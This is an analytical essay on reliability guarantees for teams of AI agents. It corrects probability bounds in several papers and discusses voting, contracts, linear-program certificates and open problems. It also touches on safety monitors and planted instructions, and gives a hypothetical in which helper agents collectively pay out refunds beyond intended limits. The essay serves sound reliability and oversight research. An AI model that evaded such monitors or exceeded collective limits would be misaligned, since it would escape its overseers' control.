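*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) shows how easily a design can take too much credit for redundancy. It proposes that several agents vote on each step, with a target of 3.4 failures per million. According to the paper, 11 agents that each fail 5% of the time can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. But its own formula puts the system's failure rate at

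(1 − ρ) · P_ind + ρ · p

where ρ is the correlation, P_ind is the failure rate with independent agents, and p is the failure rate of one agent. With ρ = 0.99 and p = 0.05, the result is about 5%, so ten extra agents would achieve almost nothing. To meet the target, ρ would have to be below 0.00007. The paper seems to have solved the equation for 1 − ρ instead of ρ.

Voting also needs something to count the votes, which was ordinary code in Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests. If a language model chooses the best answer instead, it can make the same mistakes as the voters. The analysis doesn't cover that case.

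### Four formulas for three layers

Bensalem and colleagues have to combine probabilities for their care robot, which is safe only if its user, operational and functional layers all succeed. Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the layers' success probabilities, and let F_U, F_O and F_F be the events that they fail. The paper gives four formulas:

B1: P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

B2: P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 + P(F_U ∩ F_O) + P(F_U ∩ F_F) + P(F_O ∩ F_F)

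B3: P(safe) = 1 − P(F_U ∪ F_O ∪ F_F)

B4: P(safe) = p_U · p_O|U · p_F|OU

In B4, p_O|U is the probability that the operational layer succeeds given that the user layer has succeeded, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional layer succeeds given that the user and operational layers have both succeeded.

B1 starts from 1 and subtracts each layer's failure rate. This is exact if no two layers ever fail on the same run. Otherwise, B1 subtracts the runs with multiple failures more than once. B2 is meant to correct for this, but it overcorrects when all three layers fail on the same run. B1 subtracts that run three times and B2 adds it back three times, so B2 counts it as safe.

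Suppose the three layers always fail together, on 5% of runs, so the system is safe on the other 95%. B1 gives 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95 − 2 = 0.85. B2 adds three terms of 0.05 to get 1.00, which would certify the system as perfectly safe.

The paper does not include this counterexample, but its appendix contains the same contradiction. For one set of illustrative figures, it lists 0.830 as the lower bound from B2 and 0.826 as the exact value from B3. The difference, 0.004, is the probability that all three layers fail. B2 always exceeds the true value by this probability, so it is an upper bound.

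A valid lower bound adds only two of the three pairwise terms, preferably the two largest. A run on which all three layers fail then counts as minus three plus two, so the bound still subtracts it once. A run on which exactly two fail counts as minus two plus at most one, so no unsafe run can count as safe. In the example, this gives 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.95, the true value. With the appendix's figures it gives 0.810, which is below 0.826, as it should be.

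B4 is exact and doesn't need independence. In the test with two copies of Mistral Small, the first copy succeeded on 60.6% of missions. The second met its contract on about 63% of all missions, but on 98.6% of those where the first had succeeded. Multiplying 0.606 by 0.986 gives 0.597, the share of missions on which both succeeded. A designer who measures B on the tasks that A has handled correctly can therefore do without C5. But running the whole chain also lets the designer count complete successes directly, so B4 is mainly useful for showing which stage loses the most missions.

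The appendix's figures can't all describe one system. The formulas B3 and B4 are both exact, so they should give the same result, but the figures give 0.826 for B3 and 0.857 for B4. The paper's value of 0.94 for p_O|U implies that the user and operational layers fail together on 4.3% of runs, whereas the calculation for B3 uses 2%. The figures are only illustrations, but anyone who estimates these quantities separately could get similarly inconsistent results.

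### Lower bounds without independence

If nobody has measured how often the agents fail together, only the approach of B1 is available. For m agents, it gives

P(all succeed) ≥ max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1))

This bound is quite good for reliable agents. For the chain of five agents and four handoffs, it gives 1 − 5 × 0.05 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.67, compared with 0.71 under independence. But it falls to zero once the failure rates add up to 1. For example, four agents that each succeed on 75% of tasks might each fail on a different quarter, leaving no task on which all four succeed.

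Measuring how often groups of agents succeed together gives a better bound. Suppose three agents each succeed with probability 0.6, and any two of them both succeed with probability 0.465. Let t be the unknown probability that all three succeed. A given pair then succeeds without the third agent with probability 0.465 − t. A given agent succeeds alone with probability 0.6 − 2 × 0.465 + t, which is t − 0.33. Since probabilities can't be negative,

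0.330 ≤ t ≤ 0.465

Every value in this range is consistent with the measurements, so only more data could narrow it. The success rates alone would give a lower bound of zero.

If the agents are redundant, the same measurements bound the probability that all three fail. This probability is 0.595 − t, so it lies between about 13% and 26.5%. If the agents failed independently, it would be 0.4³, or 6.4%.

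With more agents, the calculation becomes a linear program, which finds the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of each possible pattern of successes and failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues also allow for sampling error by replacing each measured frequency with a confidence interval. This gives a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence, however the agents' failures are related, provided the tasks are independent draws from the same source.

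One test of the method used four copies of one model and 717 missions. From the success rates of single agents and pairs, the program certified that all four succeed with a probability of at least 24.55%. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this lower bound to 41.16%. All four succeeded on 53.3% of missions.

Those gains are less useful than they look, because the four agents had worked on the same missions and the researchers could count how often all of them succeeded. That count gives a lower bound of about 0.50. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the direct count when the whole system has run. The linear program is for agents that have been tested in overlapping groups but never all together. It also becomes impractical for large teams, because the number of patterns doubles with each added agent and reaches about 10¹⁵ for fifty agents.

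Pairwise data can also fail to show dependence among three or more agents. Suppose three agents each succeed half the time, and on every task either exactly two succeed or none does, with the four possible patterns equally likely. Any two of the agents are independent. Multiplying the three success rates gives a 12.5% chance that all three succeed on a task, but the actual chance is zero.

Engineers often fill such gaps by fitting a statistical model of how failures are related. In the example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.465, a common model gives t = 0.392, but the true value could be as low as 0.330. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated that worst case. The model's lower bounds, which should have been correct 95% of the time, were correct in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and in 1% of trials with 2,000. They were correct less often with more tasks because the additional data moved them closer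 to the model's incorrect estimate.

### Dividing a shared requirement

Sometimes the agents in a team can't all do their jobs perfectly, even if none makes a mistake. The team's contract then has to specify which agent may do its job less than perfectly. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2024) extends assume-guarantee contracts to such cases.

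In their example, two vehicles carry goods to a construction site and a third provides a video feed. Whenever the site calls, the video vehicle and at least one carrier must arrive within two time steps. Each carrier should also avoid travelling in bad weather and should regularly spend two consecutive steps at its base. Each vehicle's own requirements have a weight of 1/6, and the shared requirement has a weight of 1/2.

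If calls and bad weather never stop, the team can't score 1. One option is for both carriers to travel in bad weather, which halves their individual scores:

1/6 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/6

Alternatively, one carrier makes every trip and scores 0 because it never rests, while the other stays at its base and scores 1. The total is again 5/6. Either plan works only if both carriers follow it, because if each leaves the trips to the other, neither answers the call.

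The contract therefore lists the permitted ways to divide each total score. For each total, it also gives every agent an assumption and a guarantee, and each agent's assumption must follow from the other agents' guarantees taken together. The assumptions and guarantees are all safety properties, for which circular reasoning can be sound. Dewes and Dimitrova prove that agents that meet such a contract achieve the best total score the environment allows, and that every team that achieves that score has such a contract.

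This is more informative for other components than Ye and Tan's weighted criteria, which don't specify which criteria an agent will meet. But the theory covers only a fixed set of finite-state agents that communicate by yes-or-no signals visible to every agent, and the shared requirement must be a safety property. Few teams of language-model agents meet these conditions.

### What nobody has proved

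One obstacle is that agents send each other prose. C2 requires A's postcondition to imply B's precondition, and a program can check this for a number between 0 and 500 but not for a paragraph of advice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that later agents may accept a single invented fact as a premise, which makes their failures connected and hard to detect. Bensalem and colleagues leave teams of agents as an open problem, but suggest a further layer that traces every instruction to a person with the authority to give it. This would help against planted instructions, but an honest agent with proper authority can still pass on a false statement. Designers can avoid part of the problem by having agents exchange typed data wherever possible.

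Loops are another obstacle, because the composition theorem and B4 both describe a sequence with a beginning and an end, whereas a reviewer may send a draft back to its author several times. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) adapts the mathematics of error-correcting codes to networks in which agents exchange messages over several rounds. Its model divides a task into many small claims, such as the steps of a proof, and verifying agents check them in small groups. If a group passes, every claim in it is correct. If the group fails, the verifier can identify the wrong claim only when it already knows that all the others are correct. Two undecided claims that always appear in the same groups may therefore stay undecided, however many rounds the agents run.

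For large networks with few short loops, the theory predicts what share of the claims will remain undecided. Short loops leave some errors that the main formula doesn't predict. More seriously, the theory assumes that agents may abstain or lose messages but never confirm a false claim, and that their failures are not correlated. These assumptions are reasonable for a proof checker, but not for a language model that reviews another model's prose. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik acknowledge that confident errors and correlated failures need a different theory.

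Teams also change while they work, for example when a planner starts new helpers or an operator upgrades a model. Bhardwaj and colleagues' certificates do not cover a team after any such change. According to Dantas and colleagues, no existing system gives formal guarantees for an agent's whole task, and the guarantees from monitors cover only single steps or short sequences.

Some limits still hold when the team changes. Ten helpers that may each refund $42 on an order could together pay out $420 without any of them breaking its contract. A monitor that counts refunds for the whole team prevents this, however many helpers there are. So does dividing a fixed budget among them, as in Ye and Tan's contracts. Nobody has a comparable rule for faithfulness or good judgement.
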